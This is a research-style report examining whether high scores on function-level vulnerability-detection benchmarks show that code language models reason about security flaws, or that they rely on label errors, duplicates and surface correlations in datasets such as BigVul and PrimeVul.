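# Do code language models reason about security flaws or match surface patterns? What high vulnerability-detection scores show

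## What the benchmarks measure and three ways to score well

A software vulnerability is a flaw in a program that an attacker can exploit, for instance to crash a server, read private data or take control of a machine. Programmers have long looked for these flaws by hand and with static analysers, which check source code against rules without running it. More recently, researchers have turned to code language models, which are neural networks trained to predict text that includes large amounts of source code. Some have scored very well on benchmarks in which they must decide whether a piece of code contains a vulnerability. A high score alone does not show whether a model worked out what the code does or reached its answer in some less useful way.

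Here is a vulnerable function in C, the language of most of the code in these benchmarks:

```c
void save_name(const char *src, size_t len) {
    char buf[64];
    memcpy(buf, src, len);
    store_record(buf, len);
}
```

The second line reserves 64 bytes of memory. The third copies `len` bytes into that space, and nothing checks that `len` is at most 64. If an attacker can send a name of 200 bytes, the last 136 overwrite memory that the program uses for something else, and an attacker who chooses those bytes well may be able to take over the program. Programmers call this a buffer overflow. The repair is one line before the copy: `if (len > sizeof(buf)) return;`. The vulnerable and repaired functions share nearly all their text, and no single word in the vulnerable one is the flaw, because the flaw is that nothing limits `len` to the size of the buffer.

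### From language model to detector

The older way to make a detector is to fine-tune an existing model, which means training it further on labelled examples of one task. Steenhoek, Sharmin and colleagues (2023) describe the usual procedure in *Do Language Models Learn Semantics of Code?* They start with a model that has learned to fill in hidden fragments of code, replace the layer that predicts the fragments with a classification layer, and train the resulting model on functions labelled vulnerable or not. The finished classifier gives each function a number between 0 and 1, which the user reads as the probability that the function is vulnerable.

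Prompting doesn't change the model. The user puts the function into a written question and reads the reply. In *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models*, Ding, Fu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned open models of 60 million to 7 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). They also prompted OpenAI's much larger GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, either with two solved examples or with a request to reason step by step.

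A fine-tuned classifier trains on thousands of examples from one dataset and can learn that dataset's quirks. A prompted model gets no such training from the tester, but its original training data may have included the same code and a public report of its flaw. An agent is a prompted model with tools that let it open other files or run the program, so it does not have to judge a function from its text alone.

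### The function-level task and its labels

Most of the research uses function-level detection, in which the detector sees a single function without the rest of its program and labels it vulnerable or not. *Top Score on the Wrong Exam* (Risse, Liu and Böhme, 2024) surveyed 81 papers from leading security and software-engineering venues and found that 88% defined the problem this way. *Devign* (Zhou, Siow and colleagues, 2019) formally defines each item as a function *c* with a label *y*, which is 1 for vulnerable and 0 otherwise. The model learns to predict *y* from *c*.

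Labels come mostly from the commits, or recorded code changes, of open-source projects. A commit that repairs a vulnerability is called a fix commit. To build the dataset BigVul, Fan, Li and colleagues (2020), in *A C/C++ Code Vulnerability Dataset with Code Changes and CVE Summaries*, found fix commits by following links to code repositories from the CVE database, the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. The usual rule automatically labels each function that a fix commit changed as vulnerable before the commit and non-vulnerable after it. It labels the functions that the commit left alone as non-vulnerable. The rule assumes that fix commits change only vulnerable functions, but they often change others too.

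Devign, the oldest of the four main datasets, was built differently. Zhou and colleagues searched four C projects for commits whose messages contained security-related words, and four security researchers spent 600 hours sorting those commits into fixes and non-fixes. The vulnerable and non-vulnerable functions both come from the code as it stood before a commit. The public release covers two of the projects, FFmpeg and QEMU, and most later researchers got it through CodeXGLUE, a collection of coding benchmarks with a public leaderboard. Chen, Ding and colleagues (2023) assembled *DiverseVul* from security issue trackers and applied the mechanical rule to 797 projects. For PrimeVul, Ding and colleagues pooled the commits of BigVul, DiverseVul and two similar collections. They kept a function as vulnerable only if its commit changed no other function or if the official description of the flaw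 pointed to it, and they put the newest commits in the test set.

| Dataset | Vulnerable functions | Other functions | Share vulnerable |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devign (public release) | about 12,500 | about 14,900 | 45.6% |
| BigVul | 11,823 | 253,096 | 4.5% |
| DiverseVul | 18,945 | 330,492 | 5.4% |
| PrimeVul | 6,968 | 228,800 | 3.0% |

### Counting right and wrong answers

Most of the usual metrics depend on the last column of the table. For example, if 50 of 1,000 functions are vulnerable and a detector flags 80 functions, 40 of them correctly, it has missed 10 vulnerable functions, raised 40 false alarms and correctly cleared 910 functions.

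- Accuracy is the share of all answers that are right: 950 of 1,000, or 95%.
- Precision is the share of flagged functions that are vulnerable: 40 of 80, or 50%.
- Recall is the share of vulnerable functions that the detector flags: 40 of 50, or 80%.
- F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2PR / (P + R): here 0.62.
- The false-positive rate is the share of non-vulnerable functions that the detector flags: 40 of 950, or 4.2%.

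A program that labeled all 1,000 functions safe without reading them would also be 95% accurate. Risse and colleagues point out that the same strategy would be 95.5% accurate on BigVul. This is why researchers prefer F1 on imbalanced datasets.

F1 also depends on the share of vulnerable functions in the test set, so it can rise without the detector improving. If the same detector is tested on 500 vulnerable functions and 500 others, with the same recall and false-positive rate, it finds 400 vulnerable functions and raises about 21 false alarms. Its precision rises to 95% and its F1 to 0.87. *Pitfalls in Language Models for Code Intelligence*, a survey by She, Liu and colleagues (2023), reports on models that reached F1 above 90% on balanced data. On a realistic set in which 6% of the functions were vulnerable, their recall was still 91.24% but their F1 was 18.47%. Those figures imply a precision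 of about 10%, meaning that about nine in ten alarms were false.

The false-positive rate matters more to someone who has to act on the alarms. The best model that Chen and colleagues trained had a rate of 3.5%, which would mean about 700 false alarms in a project with 20,000 functions. Ding and colleagues therefore proposed capping this rate at 0.5% and reporting the share of vulnerabilities that the detector then misses. CodeBERT, a small code language model, had an F1 of 0.63 on BigVul after fine-tuning, but under that cap it missed 82% of the vulnerable functions.

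### The scores that raised the question

Models reach about 70% accuracy on Devign. Zhou and colleagues reached 72% in 2019 on all four of their projects, with a network built on graphs of the code. In *Uncovering the Limits of Machine Learning for Automatic Vulnerability Detection*, Risse and Böhme (2023) retrained six leading language models on the public release and measured accuracies from 63.3% to 69.3%. Labeling every function as not vulnerable would give about 54%, so the models had learned something. But their F1 averaged 0.635, about the same as the 0.63 a detector would score by flagging every function in Devign.

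The very high scores come from BigVul. In *LineVul*, Fu and Tantithamthavorn (2022) fine-tuned CodeBERT and reported an F1 of 0.91, with precision of 0.97 and recall of 0.86. The best earlier system they cited had an F1 of 0.35. Later the same year, *Dataflow Analysis-Inspired Deep Learning for Efficient Vulnerability Detection* (2022) reported an F1 of 0.96 for a language model combined with a network that imitates tracing values through a program.

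Other groups did not reproduce these scores. Ding and colleagues fine-tuned five models on BigVul and got between 0.63 and 0.68. Steenhoek and colleagues retrained LineVul on its original data split, after collapsing each run of whitespace in the code to a single space, and got 0.39. Whitespace almost never affects what a C program does. Other differences in setup may have contributed, so the comparison does not prove that LineVul relied on layout, but the gap is large enough to question what the 0.91 score measured.

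All these results come from models that are mostly tiny by 2026 standards, so they are weak evidence of what a current general-purpose model can do, and even weaker evidence of what an agent can do.

### Recall, surface correlations and reasoning

A model can score well through recall if it was trained on the test item, or a near copy, together with something that gave away the answer. For a fine-tuned classifier, this happens when the same function is in both the training set and the test set. A large general-purpose model may have been trained on the commit that fixed the flaw, and the commit message often identifies the flaw. *Learned or Memorized?* (2026) quantifies recall as the "memorization advantage", which is a model's performance on data it was trained on minus its performance on other data.

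A model can also do well on functions that were not in its training data by relying on surface correlations between the label and features that do not make code vulnerable. The crudest examples come from artificial test suites. Zhou and colleagues noted that the code in these suites sometimes contained the words "good" and "bad".

Real code has subtler patterns that a detector can exploit. Steenhoek and colleagues counted the statements in each function where a vulnerability could in principle occur, such as array accesses, pointer uses, arithmetic and calls that manage memory. In BigVul, vulnerable functions had 146 such statements on average and the others had 50. In Devign, the averages were 104 and 86. A detector that flagged functions with many such statements would therefore beat chance on BigVul without checking whether any of them was safe. Machine-learning researchers call reliance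 on such patterns shortcut learning. *How Code Representation Shapes False-Positive Dynamics in Cross-Language LLM Vulnerability Detection* (2026) credits the term to Geirhos and colleagues and applies it to vulnerability detectors. A shortcut learned in training also works on the test set because both sets come from the same collection process.

The remaining explanation is that the model reasons about the program, meaning only that its answers depend on the code's security-relevant behaviour. Reasoning in this sense does not imply consciousness or require written steps, so a classifier that outputs one number could qualify. Writing a fluent explanation, as a chatbot can, is not enough to qualify.

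Steenhoek and colleagues illustrate the difference with a snippet that creates a buffer with 10 slots, prints its size, and then accesses slot 11. Their imaginary Model A flags the snippet because it contains a `printf`, a harmless printing command that happened to appear with the "vulnerable" label in training. Model B flags it because a buffer is created and then accessed, but it cannot determine whether the access is in bounds, so it will also flag safe code. Model C follows the path through the code, tracks the buffer's size, and compares each access with it.

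Model B is hard to classify because it attends to the right part of the code but still cannot determine whether it is vulnerable. Real detectors may well mix methods too. One model might recall a famous bug in the Linux kernel, fall back on counting pointers in a long unfamiliar function, and correctly follow the arithmetic in a short one. The question is therefore how much a model reasons and how much it matches patterns, and the answer can differ between models and between kinds of flaw.

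### Two expectations and what they can separate

Most experiments on this question rest on two expectations, which Risse and Böhme state precisely. They imagine an oracle *g* that labels every piece of code *c* correctly, so *g(c)* is 1 if the code is vulnerable and 0 if it is not. An edit *t* turns *c* into *t(c)*.

Invariance means that if the edit leaves the correct label unchanged, so that *g(t(c)) = g(c)*, the detector's answer should not change either. In the example above, renaming `buf` to `tmp` or inserting a comment would not affect the overflow. Experimenters mostly use meaning-preserving edits like these, which leave all of the program's behaviour unchanged, because the correct label then clearly stays the same.

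If the edit reverses the correct label, so that *g(t(c)) = 1 − g(c)*, a detector that was right before should reverse its answer, a property called sensitivity. Adding the missing length check to `save_name` is one such edit, and fix commits provide thousands of real examples.

A detector can be perfectly invariant by flagging everything, or perfectly sensitive by changing its answer after every edit, so each expectation is of little use without the other. A detector that follows the program's behaviour should meet both.

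The explanations make different predictions, for these two tests and for the other kinds of experiment that researchers have tried:

| Test | Mostly recall | Mostly surface correlations | Mostly reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| New items, collected the same way | Score falls | Score holds | Score holds |
| A simple classifier given only word counts or code metrics | Scores well below the model | Scores close to the model | Scores well below the model, unless the data are easy to exploit |
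| Meaning-preserving edits | Score falls if the memory depends on exact wording | Score falls if the edit disturbs the feature in use | Score holds |
| A vulnerable function and its patched version | Right on both only if the model has seen both | Usually the same answer twice | Answer reverses |
| Fine-tuning data without the usual correlations | Little change on items already seen | Score falls | Score holds, if enough examples remain |
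| Explanations and influential lines | May repeat a published description | Point to irrelevant or generic features | Point to the cause |
| Vulnerabilities nobody had reported | Finds only copies of known flaws | Many false alarms | Finds some, with valid grounds |

These are tendencies, and several cells can mislead. A model that recognises a function from its general shape will still recall the answer after someone renames the variables, so a steady score under meaning-preserving edits does not rule out recall. A falling score does not rule out reasoning either, because a model can follow a program's behaviour in plain code but fail to follow it once an experimenter adds clutter.

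Patched versions can also mislead, because the patch can itself be a surface feature. Suppose a detector has learned to associate a length check just before a copy with the label "non-vulnerable". It will flag the original `save_name` and clear the repaired one, so it will appear to understand both. Changing the check to `if (len > 640) return;` would reveal the shortcut. The buffer still holds only 64 bytes, so the function would be vulnerable again, but the detector would clear it anyway.

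## Audits of the datasets: wrong labels, duplicates and missing context

All of these tests compare a detector's answer with a label. The results mean little if the label is wrong, or if the function doesn't contain the information needed to decide whether it is vulnerable. Several groups have checked for both problems by hand and found that they are common.

### How many of the labels are right

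The largest of these audits is by Risse and colleagues. They randomly sampled 100 functions labelled vulnerable from each of Devign, BigVul and DiverseVul. Two security researchers independently read every function, its fix commit and, where one existed, the public report of the flaw. The researchers had 15 minutes per function to decide whether it was the source of a vulnerability. If a check in either the function or its caller would have fixed the flaw, they attributed it to the function alone. The work took more than 150 hours.

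Of the 100 functions from each dataset, 47 in Devign, 39 in BigVul and 65 in DiverseVul were really vulnerable. Even with the whole repository available, the researchers agreed on only 82% of the functions before discussing the rest. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.64, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

The wrong labels had three causes:

| Why the label was wrong | Devign | BigVul | DiverseVul |
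|---|---|---|---|
| The commit did not repair a vulnerability | 27 | 13 | 1 |
| The function changed only to fit a repair elsewhere | 19 | 29 | 23 |
| The change was unrelated, such as tidied spacing or comments | 4 | 19 | 11 |
| All wrong labels | 50 | 61 | 35 |

The middle row follows from the usual labelling rule. Suppose a developer fixes a buffer overflow by adding a buffer-size argument to a function. Every caller must now supply that argument, so the same commit changes all the callers, and the rule labels them all vulnerable. In Devign, by contrast, more than half of the wrong labels came from commits unrelated to any vulnerability, even though its makers spent 600 hours sorting commits.

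Other audits reached quite different figures. In *Data Quality for Software Vulnerability Datasets*, Croft, Babar and Kholoosi (2023) checked 70 functions per dataset, and Ding and colleagues checked 50. Chen and colleagues checked 50 functions from DiverseVul and another 50 from BigVul and two similar datasets combined.

| Audit | Devign labels correct | BigVul labels correct | DiverseVul labels correct |
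|---|---|---|---|
| Croft and colleagues | 80% | 54% | – |
| Chen and colleagues | – | 25% | 60% |
| Ding and colleagues | 24% | – | – |
| Risse and colleagues | 47% | 39% | 65% |

Samples this small have a margin of error of ten points or more either way, but that can't explain a range from 24% to 80% for Devign. Much of the gap comes from differences in what the auditors counted as a vulnerable function. According to Risse and colleagues, the 80% figure also covers functions labelled secure, whose labels are more often right, and comes from counting a function as vulnerable even if it only calls a vulnerable one. Ding and colleagues were much stricter and rejected a label when the flaw was spread over several functions. No audit found that much more than half of BigVul's labels were correct.

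### What a perfect detector would score

Given these error rates, a detector that flagged every real vulnerability and nothing else would flag about 39 of every 100 BigVul functions labelled vulnerable, so its recall would be 0.39. Even with a precision of 1, its F1 would be 2 × 0.39 / 1.39, or 0.56, compared with the 0.91 reported for LineVul.

LineVul scored higher than a perfect detector would have, which was possible only because it also flagged functions wrongly labelled vulnerable. Its recall of 0.86 means that it flagged 86 of every 100 functions labelled vulnerable. At most 39 of those 86 had a vulnerability, so at least 47, more than half, counted as successes only because their labels were wrong.

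Even under less strict assumptions than the audit's, a perfect detector would score well below LineVul's 0.91. With the more generous 54% from Croft and colleagues, it would get 0.70. It is also arguably fair to flag a function that had to change because of a nearby flaw, and counting those 29 functions as vulnerable brings the figure to 0.81. Some of LineVul's score must therefore reflect regularities in how BigVul's makers collected and labelled the code.

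The same calculation casts much less doubt on the other scores. On Devign, a perfect detector would have an F1 of about 0.64 and an accuracy of about 76%, and real models get roughly 0.64 and 70%. On DiverseVul, it would have an F1 of 0.79, far above any score Chen and colleagues measured. When Ding and colleagues retrained models on BigVul, they got an F1 of 0.63 to 0.68, which falls between the strict and the generous estimates. Wrong labels alone therefore show that the highest BigVul scores measure something other than finding vulnerabilities, but they don't explain the ordinary scores.

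Wrong labels also lower the scores of good detectors. A perfect detector would appear to miss 61% of the functions labelled vulnerable in BigVul, and a developer who looked only at F1 scores would choose LineVul instead.

### Whether the function alone can settle the answer

The two researchers then examined the 151 functions that really were vulnerable and concluded that a reader could not identify the flaw in any of them from the function alone. They agreed much more closely on this than on the labels, with a kappa of 0.96.

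Risse and colleagues illustrate the problem with a known flaw, CVE-2021-29599, in the machine-learning library TensorFlow Lite. The function cuts an input into equal slices, and stripped to its essentials it does this:

```c
int slice_size(int input_size, int num_splits) {
    if (input_size % num_splits != 0) return -1;
    return input_size / num_splits;
}
```

The second line computes the remainder and rejects uneven splits. An input of 12 gives slices of 4 when `num_splits` is 3, and an error when it is 5. If `num_splits` is 0, this check divides by zero and the program crashes. Whether an attacker can cause the crash depends on the code that calls the function. The same function text is vulnerable in a program where one caller takes the number from a file that an attacker can supply, but not in a program where every caller rejects 0 first.

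The `save_name` function from the start of this report has the same property, because it is safe in a program where every caller limits `len` to 64. In 40% to 47% of the real cases, depending on the dataset, the missing information was about the function's arguments, as it is here. In another 43% to 52%, it was in another function that the code called. The remaining cases depended on type declarations, global variables or the machine on which the program ran.

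Most single functions therefore have no oracle *g(c)* that can label them correctly from their code *c* alone. The correct label is *g(c, k)*, where *k* is the rest of the program, because the same *c* can be vulnerable with one *k* and safe with another. A function-level detector can at most estimate P(*y* = 1 | *c*), the probability that a function with this text is vulnerable across the kinds of program in which such functions appear.

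Labels of "secure" have the same weakness. The team took 30 functions labelled secure from each dataset, tried to invent a reasonable setting in which each would be vulnerable, and succeeded for 82 of the 90. This is less damaging than it sounds, because many C functions misbehave when a caller passes an invalid pointer, and programmers routinely rely on callers not to do so. The result shows that a function can't be proved safe from its text alone, but an experienced reader may still have some idea which functions to worry about.

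If a function doesn't determine its label, a detector can't score highly by deduction from the function alone. Risse and colleagues go further and call spurious correlations "the only plausible explanation" for good results, partly because a simple classifier that saw only word counts also scored well. But they also say in the same paper that they did not prove that leading detectors rely on such correlations.

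Estimating risk from incomplete information is a legitimate skill. A security engineer who reads an unchecked copy in a function that handles network packets will rate it as more dangerous than the same copy in a function that formats a fixed menu. The engineer doesn't know what the callers do, but knows how programs usually work, and will be right more often than chance. A model could do the same, and its score would then reflect some understanding of security even though it had deduced nothing. Such estimates could explain the modest scores on Devign, but not the score of 0.91 on BigVul, because even a perfect estimate of the real risk wouldn't reveal which harmless functions had been mislabeled.

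A large general-purpose model may supply some of the context missing from a code sample. For example, a model trained on the Linux source code may have learned what a particular Linux helper function returns. But it could also have memorized whether the sample is vulnerable.

The figure of 151 out of 151 also depends on the sample, which was mostly C code with many memory-handling errors. These errors usually depend on sizes and pointers that come from outside the function, whereas a password written into the source code is visible without seeing any caller. *Out of Distribution, Out of Luck* (Li, Bui and colleagues, 2025) introduces BenchVul, a test set of functions that contain all the information needed to judge them. It has 50 vulnerable functions and their repaired versions for each of 25 common types of weakness. Seven researchers reviewed 275 of these pairs and judged that 92% were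 genuine, self-contained and correctly classified. For some types, the team couldn't find enough real examples and had language models write the rest. This fits the view that self-contained vulnerable functions are scarce in the existing data, at least for those types.

Missing context can also make a sound argument count as an error. Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the example of CVE-2017-7875 in *Everything You Wanted to Know About LLM-based Vulnerability Detection*. The vulnerable function stored the length of a message in a variable too small for lengths above 64 kilobytes, so it could reserve too little memory and then write past the end. The patch enlarged the variable. Given only the patched function, OpenAI's GPT-4o flagged a call to `erealloc`, which reserves memory, because the call might fail and return nothing usable. That would be a good objection to the standard function `realloc`,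 but this program's `erealloc` shuts the program down when it fails, so the danger never arises. The benchmark would score GPT-4o's answer as simply a false alarm.

The reverse happened with the vulnerable version. GPT-4o matched the label by flagging it, but objected to a different line, which assumed a message of at least 12 bytes and caused no problem in practice. A function-level score can therefore underrate a model's reasoning on one function and overrate it on another, and the total doesn't show how far these errors cancel out.

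Li, Xu and colleagues therefore supplied the missing code, which averaged about 13,000 tokens (word fragments) per function. The best of their 13 models, DeepSeek-R1, then reached 67% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. This suggests that function-only tests underestimate general-purpose models. But the researchers used their knowledge of each flaw to choose the context and mark the relevant statements, and someone looking for an unknown vulnerability would not have that knowledge.

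### Copies of test items in the training data

Programmers copy code constantly, and one function can enter a dataset several times through different commits, so copies can land on both sides of the split between training and test data. (Whether a large model saw the item before fine-tuning is a separate question.)

Ding and colleagues searched for such copies by removing spaces, tabs and line breaks from every vulnerable test function and comparing it with the training set. In BigVul, 12.7% of these functions had an exact copy there. The figure was 18.9% for a similar dataset called CVEfixes, 3.3% for DiverseVul and 0.6% for the public release of Devign. DiverseVul's makers had removed duplicates, but without first stripping the spacing, so copies that differed only in indentation remained.

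Some duplicate functions in BigVul had contradictory labels. The same function was labelled non-vulnerable as the version after one commit and vulnerable as the version before another. A model that had memorised one copy could therefore misclassify the other in the test set.

Exact copies can inflate a score on BigVul, but they cannot account for most of LineVul's correct detections there. A detector that recognised all the copied functions and no others would have a recall of at most 0.127, whereas LineVul's is 0.86.

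Near copies are harder to count than exact ones. Ding and colleagues point out that one commit often fixes the same mistake in several functions in the same way. A random split scatters these functions over the training and test sets, so training can give a model strong hints about the test functions. A random split also lets a model train on code from 2020 and be tested on code from 2015, whereas in practice it would be used on code newer than its training data.

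### How PrimeVul tries to fix this, and what happened to the scores

Ding and colleagues built PrimeVul to remove as many of these faults as possible without labelling everything by hand. They left Devign's commits out of the pool because so many had nothing to do with security. Then they stripped the spacing from each function and computed a hash, a short value that is the same for identical texts and almost certainly different otherwise. They discarded functions whose hash was the same before and after the commit, since only the layout had changed, and kept one copy of each of the others.

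The labelling rules exclude most ambiguous cases. One rule accepts a function only if the commit changed no other function. The other accepts a function if the official description of the flaw names it, or if it is the only changed function in a file that the description names. In manual checks of 50 functions for each rule, the first gave correct labels 86% of the time and the second 92%.

Finally, the team sorted the commits by date and used the oldest 80% of the data for training, the next 10% for tuning, and the newest 10% for testing. It kept all functions from the same commit in the same set. No vulnerable function in the test set has an exact copy in the training set.

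Models scored much lower on PrimeVul. StarCoder2, an open model with 7 billion parameters, had an F1 of 0.68 when fine-tuned and tested on BigVul. When tested on PrimeVul, it scored 0.03 after training on BigVul and 0.18 after training on PrimeVul's own training set. The paper's summary compares the 0.68 with the 0.03 rather than the 0.18, and that comparison has become a standard illustration of how misleading the older benchmarks are.

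| StarCoder2, 7 billion parameters | F1 |
|---|---|
| Trained and tested on BigVul | 0.68 |
| Trained on BigVul, tested on PrimeVul | 0.03 |
| Trained and tested on PrimeVul | 0.18 |

The fall from 0.68 to 0.18 is the fairer measure of the cleaning's effect. The other four models that the team fine-tuned on PrimeVul scored between 0.20 and 0.21. Flagging every function in the PrimeVul test set would give an F1 of about 0.05, so these models had learned something, but not much.

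A small part of the drop comes from F1's dependence on the share of vulnerable functions, which is 2.7% in the PrimeVul test set and 4.5% in BigVul as a whole. For a detector with equal precision and recall, that change alone would lower an F1 of 0.68 to about 0.61. PrimeVul also improved the labels, removed copies and split the data by date, all at once, so the rest of the drop could come from any of these changes or a mixture. The contrast shows that BigVul was easy in ways that PrimeVul isn't, but not which shortcut the models had been using.

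PrimeVul also leaves the problem of missing context unsolved, because it still presents functions one at a time. Ding and colleagues themselves say that the task "may be asking an impossible question". A score of 0.18 could mean that a model can't reason about code, or that it reasons tolerably but lacks the information it needs.

### Training on one dataset and testing on another

A detector that has learned what makes code vulnerable should keep most of its skill on functions that someone else collected. Chen and colleagues ran a mild version of this test by holding out whole projects. F1 was 0.49 on new functions from projects the model had trained on, and 0.094 on functions from projects it had never seen. They were unsure why. The models may have fitted the habits of particular programmers. They may also have learned facts that are useful only within one project, such as which of its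 helper functions check their inputs.

Lu and Lagaisse (2025), in *From Lab to Reality*, ran the test across datasets. They trained four detectors on each of four datasets and then tested every version on all four, after removing duplicate functions within each dataset. Two of the detectors were networks built on graphs of the code, and the other two were small language models. One dataset was Juliet, a large artificial test suite. Another was ICVul, a newer collection with more careful filtering of fix commits. The F1 scores for LineVul were:

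| LineVul trained on | Tested on Juliet | Tested on Devign | Tested on BigVul | Tested on ICVul |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Juliet | 0.95 | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.51 |
| Devign | 0.53 | 0.60 | 0.09 | 0.56 |
| BigVul | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.91 | 0.13 |
| ICVul | 0.31 | 0.58 | 0.12 | 0.52 |
| *Flagging everything* | *0.54* | *0.63* | *0.11* | *0.56* |

The last row, calculated from the share of vulnerable functions in each test set, shows the score a program would get by flagging every function as vulnerable. A program could get the 0.56 on ICVul this way, and none of the transferred scores is more than slightly above this baseline.

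The version trained on BigVul had learned that vulnerable functions are rare, and it flagged only about 1% of the vulnerable functions in Devign and 8% of those in ICVul. Of the functions it flagged in ICVul, 32% were vulnerable, which is lower than the roughly 39% that random picks would yield. This suggests that the model could not tell vulnerable functions from safe ones there, and that lowering its threshold for flagging them would not have solved the problem.

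This is good evidence that LineVul's score of 0.91 depended on features peculiar to BigVul, but weaker evidence of which features. The four datasets differ in their projects, their labelling rules and their share of vulnerable functions, and Lu and Lagaisse state that their design can't separate these effects. A detector that could reason about security flaws would also score badly on a test set with many wrong labels.

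They also assembled a set of 200 vulnerabilities that Linux and Chromium disclosed from May 2025 onwards, together with the other functions in the affected files. The trained versions of LineVul and one of the graph networks scored between 0.03 and 0.09 on this set. Flagging every function as vulnerable would score 0.04. Four general-purpose models with no fine-tuning did no better, scoring 0.01 to 0.05 when unreadable answers counted as errors. These were open models of 16 to 32 billion parameters, limited to 384 tokens per answer, so they do not represent the strongest models of 2026 well, which can reason at length before answering.

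Models detect vulnerabilities in other datasets more accurately when their training data are cleaner. Li, Bui and colleagues fine-tuned UniXcoder, a language model with 125 million parameters, on several datasets and tested each version on BenchVul, where half the functions are vulnerable and guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. Trained on BigVul, UniXcoder scored 77.6% on held-out BigVul functions and 51.9% on BenchVul. The team then made a training set, TitanVul, by merging seven public datasets and using language models to discard fixes that were dubious or impossible to understand from one function. Trained on TitanVul, UniXcoder scored 58.4% on held-out TitanVul functions and 76.7% on BenchVul. Training on the merged datasets without this filtering gave 64.7% on BenchVul, so more data alone did not produce the gain.

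UniXcoder trained on PrimeVul scored 54.9% on PrimeVul's own held-out functions, hardly better than guessing, but 70.6% on the C and C++ part of BenchVul. The model had learned something that carried over to functions from a different collection, and PrimeVul's own test, with its missing context, had mostly hidden this.

BenchVul scores may overstate these models' ability, however. Language models wrote some of its items and filtered both BenchVul and TitanVul, so the two sets may resemble each other in ways unrelated to security. The procedure for writing artificial examples also had a model explain each repair in a comment. If any of these comments remain in the test set, a detector could use them to identify the repaired version without understanding the C code.

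## Baselines that cannot reason: word counts and code metrics

One way to measure how well a detector can do using only surface correlations is to train a classifier on crude features, such as how often each word occurs. These features leave out the information needed to follow what a program does. If this classifier scores about as well as a language model, a detector can reach that score without understanding the program's behaviour, so the score is not evidence that the language model understands it.

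Word counts discard a great deal. Here is the body of the repaired `save_name`:

```c
char buf[64];
if (len > sizeof(buf)) return;
memcpy(buf, src, len);
store_record(buf, len);
```

And here it is with two lines swapped:

```c
char buf[64];
memcpy(buf, src, len);
if (len > sizeof(buf)) return;
store_record(buf, len);
```

The second version is vulnerable because the check comes after the copy has overflowed the buffer. But both versions contain the same words the same number of times, so a classifier that uses only word counts must classify them the same way.

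Two detectors can reach the same score in different ways, so a language model that ties with a word-count classifier isn't necessarily counting words. If the language model scores much higher, it must have used something that the word counts lack. That could be reasoning, but it could also be word order, layout or familiarity with a particular project.

### Word counts on three datasets

Risse and colleagues ran this experiment with gradient boosting, a method that adds up many small decision trees, each trained to correct the errors of the trees before it. Their classifier had no earlier training on code, and the whole process took 30 minutes on a laptop. They compared it with the best published result they found for each dataset. The last column below gives the score for flagging every function as vulnerable, calculated from each dataset's share of vulnerable functions.

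| Dataset and metric | Best published system | Word counts only | Flagging everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigVul, F1 | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| Devign, F1 | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Devign, accuracy | 68% | 63% | 46% |
| DiverseVul, F1 | 0.48 | 0.11 | 0.10 |

The word-count results cast the most doubt on BigVul, where the F1 was 0.86. That is far above the 0.56 a perfect detector would score under the strict label audit, so word counts, like LineVul, must have matched many wrong labels. It is also above the 0.63 to 0.68 that Ding and colleagues got from five fine-tuned language models, which had much more information to use. Differences in how the teams prepared the data probably explain part of the gap between word counts and the language models.

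One such difference is in trailing spaces, which are stray blanks after the code. Bian, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Mitigating fix reversal* that 59% of the functions changed by fix commits in the original BigVul contained them, compared with only 2.3% of the unchanged functions. A rule that flagged every function with trailing spaces would therefore have an F1 of about 0.57. This may partly explain why LineVul's score fell so far when Steenhoek and colleagues collapsed the whitespace. Word counts normally ignore spacing, so the gradient boosting classifier presumably relied on other regularities.

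On Devign, F1 scores are nearly useless for this comparison, because flagging every function as vulnerable scores as well as counting words. Accuracy is more informative. Labelling every function safe gives 54% accuracy, word counts score nine points higher than that, and the best published system scores 13 or 14 points higher. Word counts alone therefore achieve about two thirds of that system's gain over labelling every function safe.

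On DiverseVul, by contrast, word counts did hardly better than flagging everything, while CodeT5 Small, a language model with 60 million parameters, reached 0.48. The model must have used something beyond word frequencies, so vocabulary can't explain every good score in this field.

It is less clear what else the model drew on. Chen and colleagues found that their three best models had all been trained on tasks specific to code, such as recovering hidden variable and function names. CodeT5 Small, one of the three, beat models twice its size that lacked this training. The training could teach a model how programs work, or just make it better at recognising names.

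The scores are also not fully comparable. Chen and colleagues got their scores in this range on a random split of a larger collection, which combined DiverseVul with five older datasets, including BigVul and Devign. On projects absent from the training data, F1 fell below 0.1. *An Empirical Study of Deep Learning Models for Vulnerability Detection* (2022) reports the same kind of fall on another dataset, averaging 0.11 and reaching 0.32 at worst. Knowledge of particular projects could therefore explain much of the gap between scores of 0.11 and 0.48.

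The word-count results show that a detector can exploit BigVul and Devign, but not that any language model does so.

### Twenty-three measurements of a function

In *LLM-based Vulnerability Discovery through the Lens of Code Metrics*, Weissberg, Pirch and colleagues (2025) built a baseline from code metrics, numbers that software engineers have calculated since the 1970s to judge how complicated a piece of code is. They computed 23 metrics for each function from its syntax tree, a branching structure in which every statement, expression and name is a node.

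- Five metrics count "code smells", or signs of careless design: unexplained numbers, `goto` statements, function pointers, calls whose results the program ignores, and `if` statements without an `else`.
- Twelve measure complexity. They include the number of loops, the depth of nesting, and the numbers of parameters, local variables and return statements.
- Three count memory operations, namely allocations, uses of pointers to reach data, and arithmetic on pointers.
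- Three describe the tree itself by its number of nodes, its height and its average number of branches per node.

Every metric is calculated by filtering, mapping and reducing. To count unexplained numbers, the filter picks out every number written in the code. The mapping gives each one the value 1, except for −1, 0 and 1, which get 0 because programmers use them all the time. The reduction adds up the values. The original `save_name` contains one number, 64, so it scores 1. A few of the other metrics come out as follows:

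| Metric | Vulnerable `save_name` | Repaired `save_name` |
|---|---|---|
| Unexplained numbers | 1 | 1 |
| Local variables | 1 | 1 |
| Calls whose results the program ignores | 2 | 2 |
| `if` statements without an `else` | 0 | 1 |
| Return statements | 0 | 1 |

The repair raises two of these counts and lowers none, so a classifier that has learned to associate high counts with danger would rate the repaired function as riskier. Swapping the check and the copy, as above, changes none of the 23 metrics.

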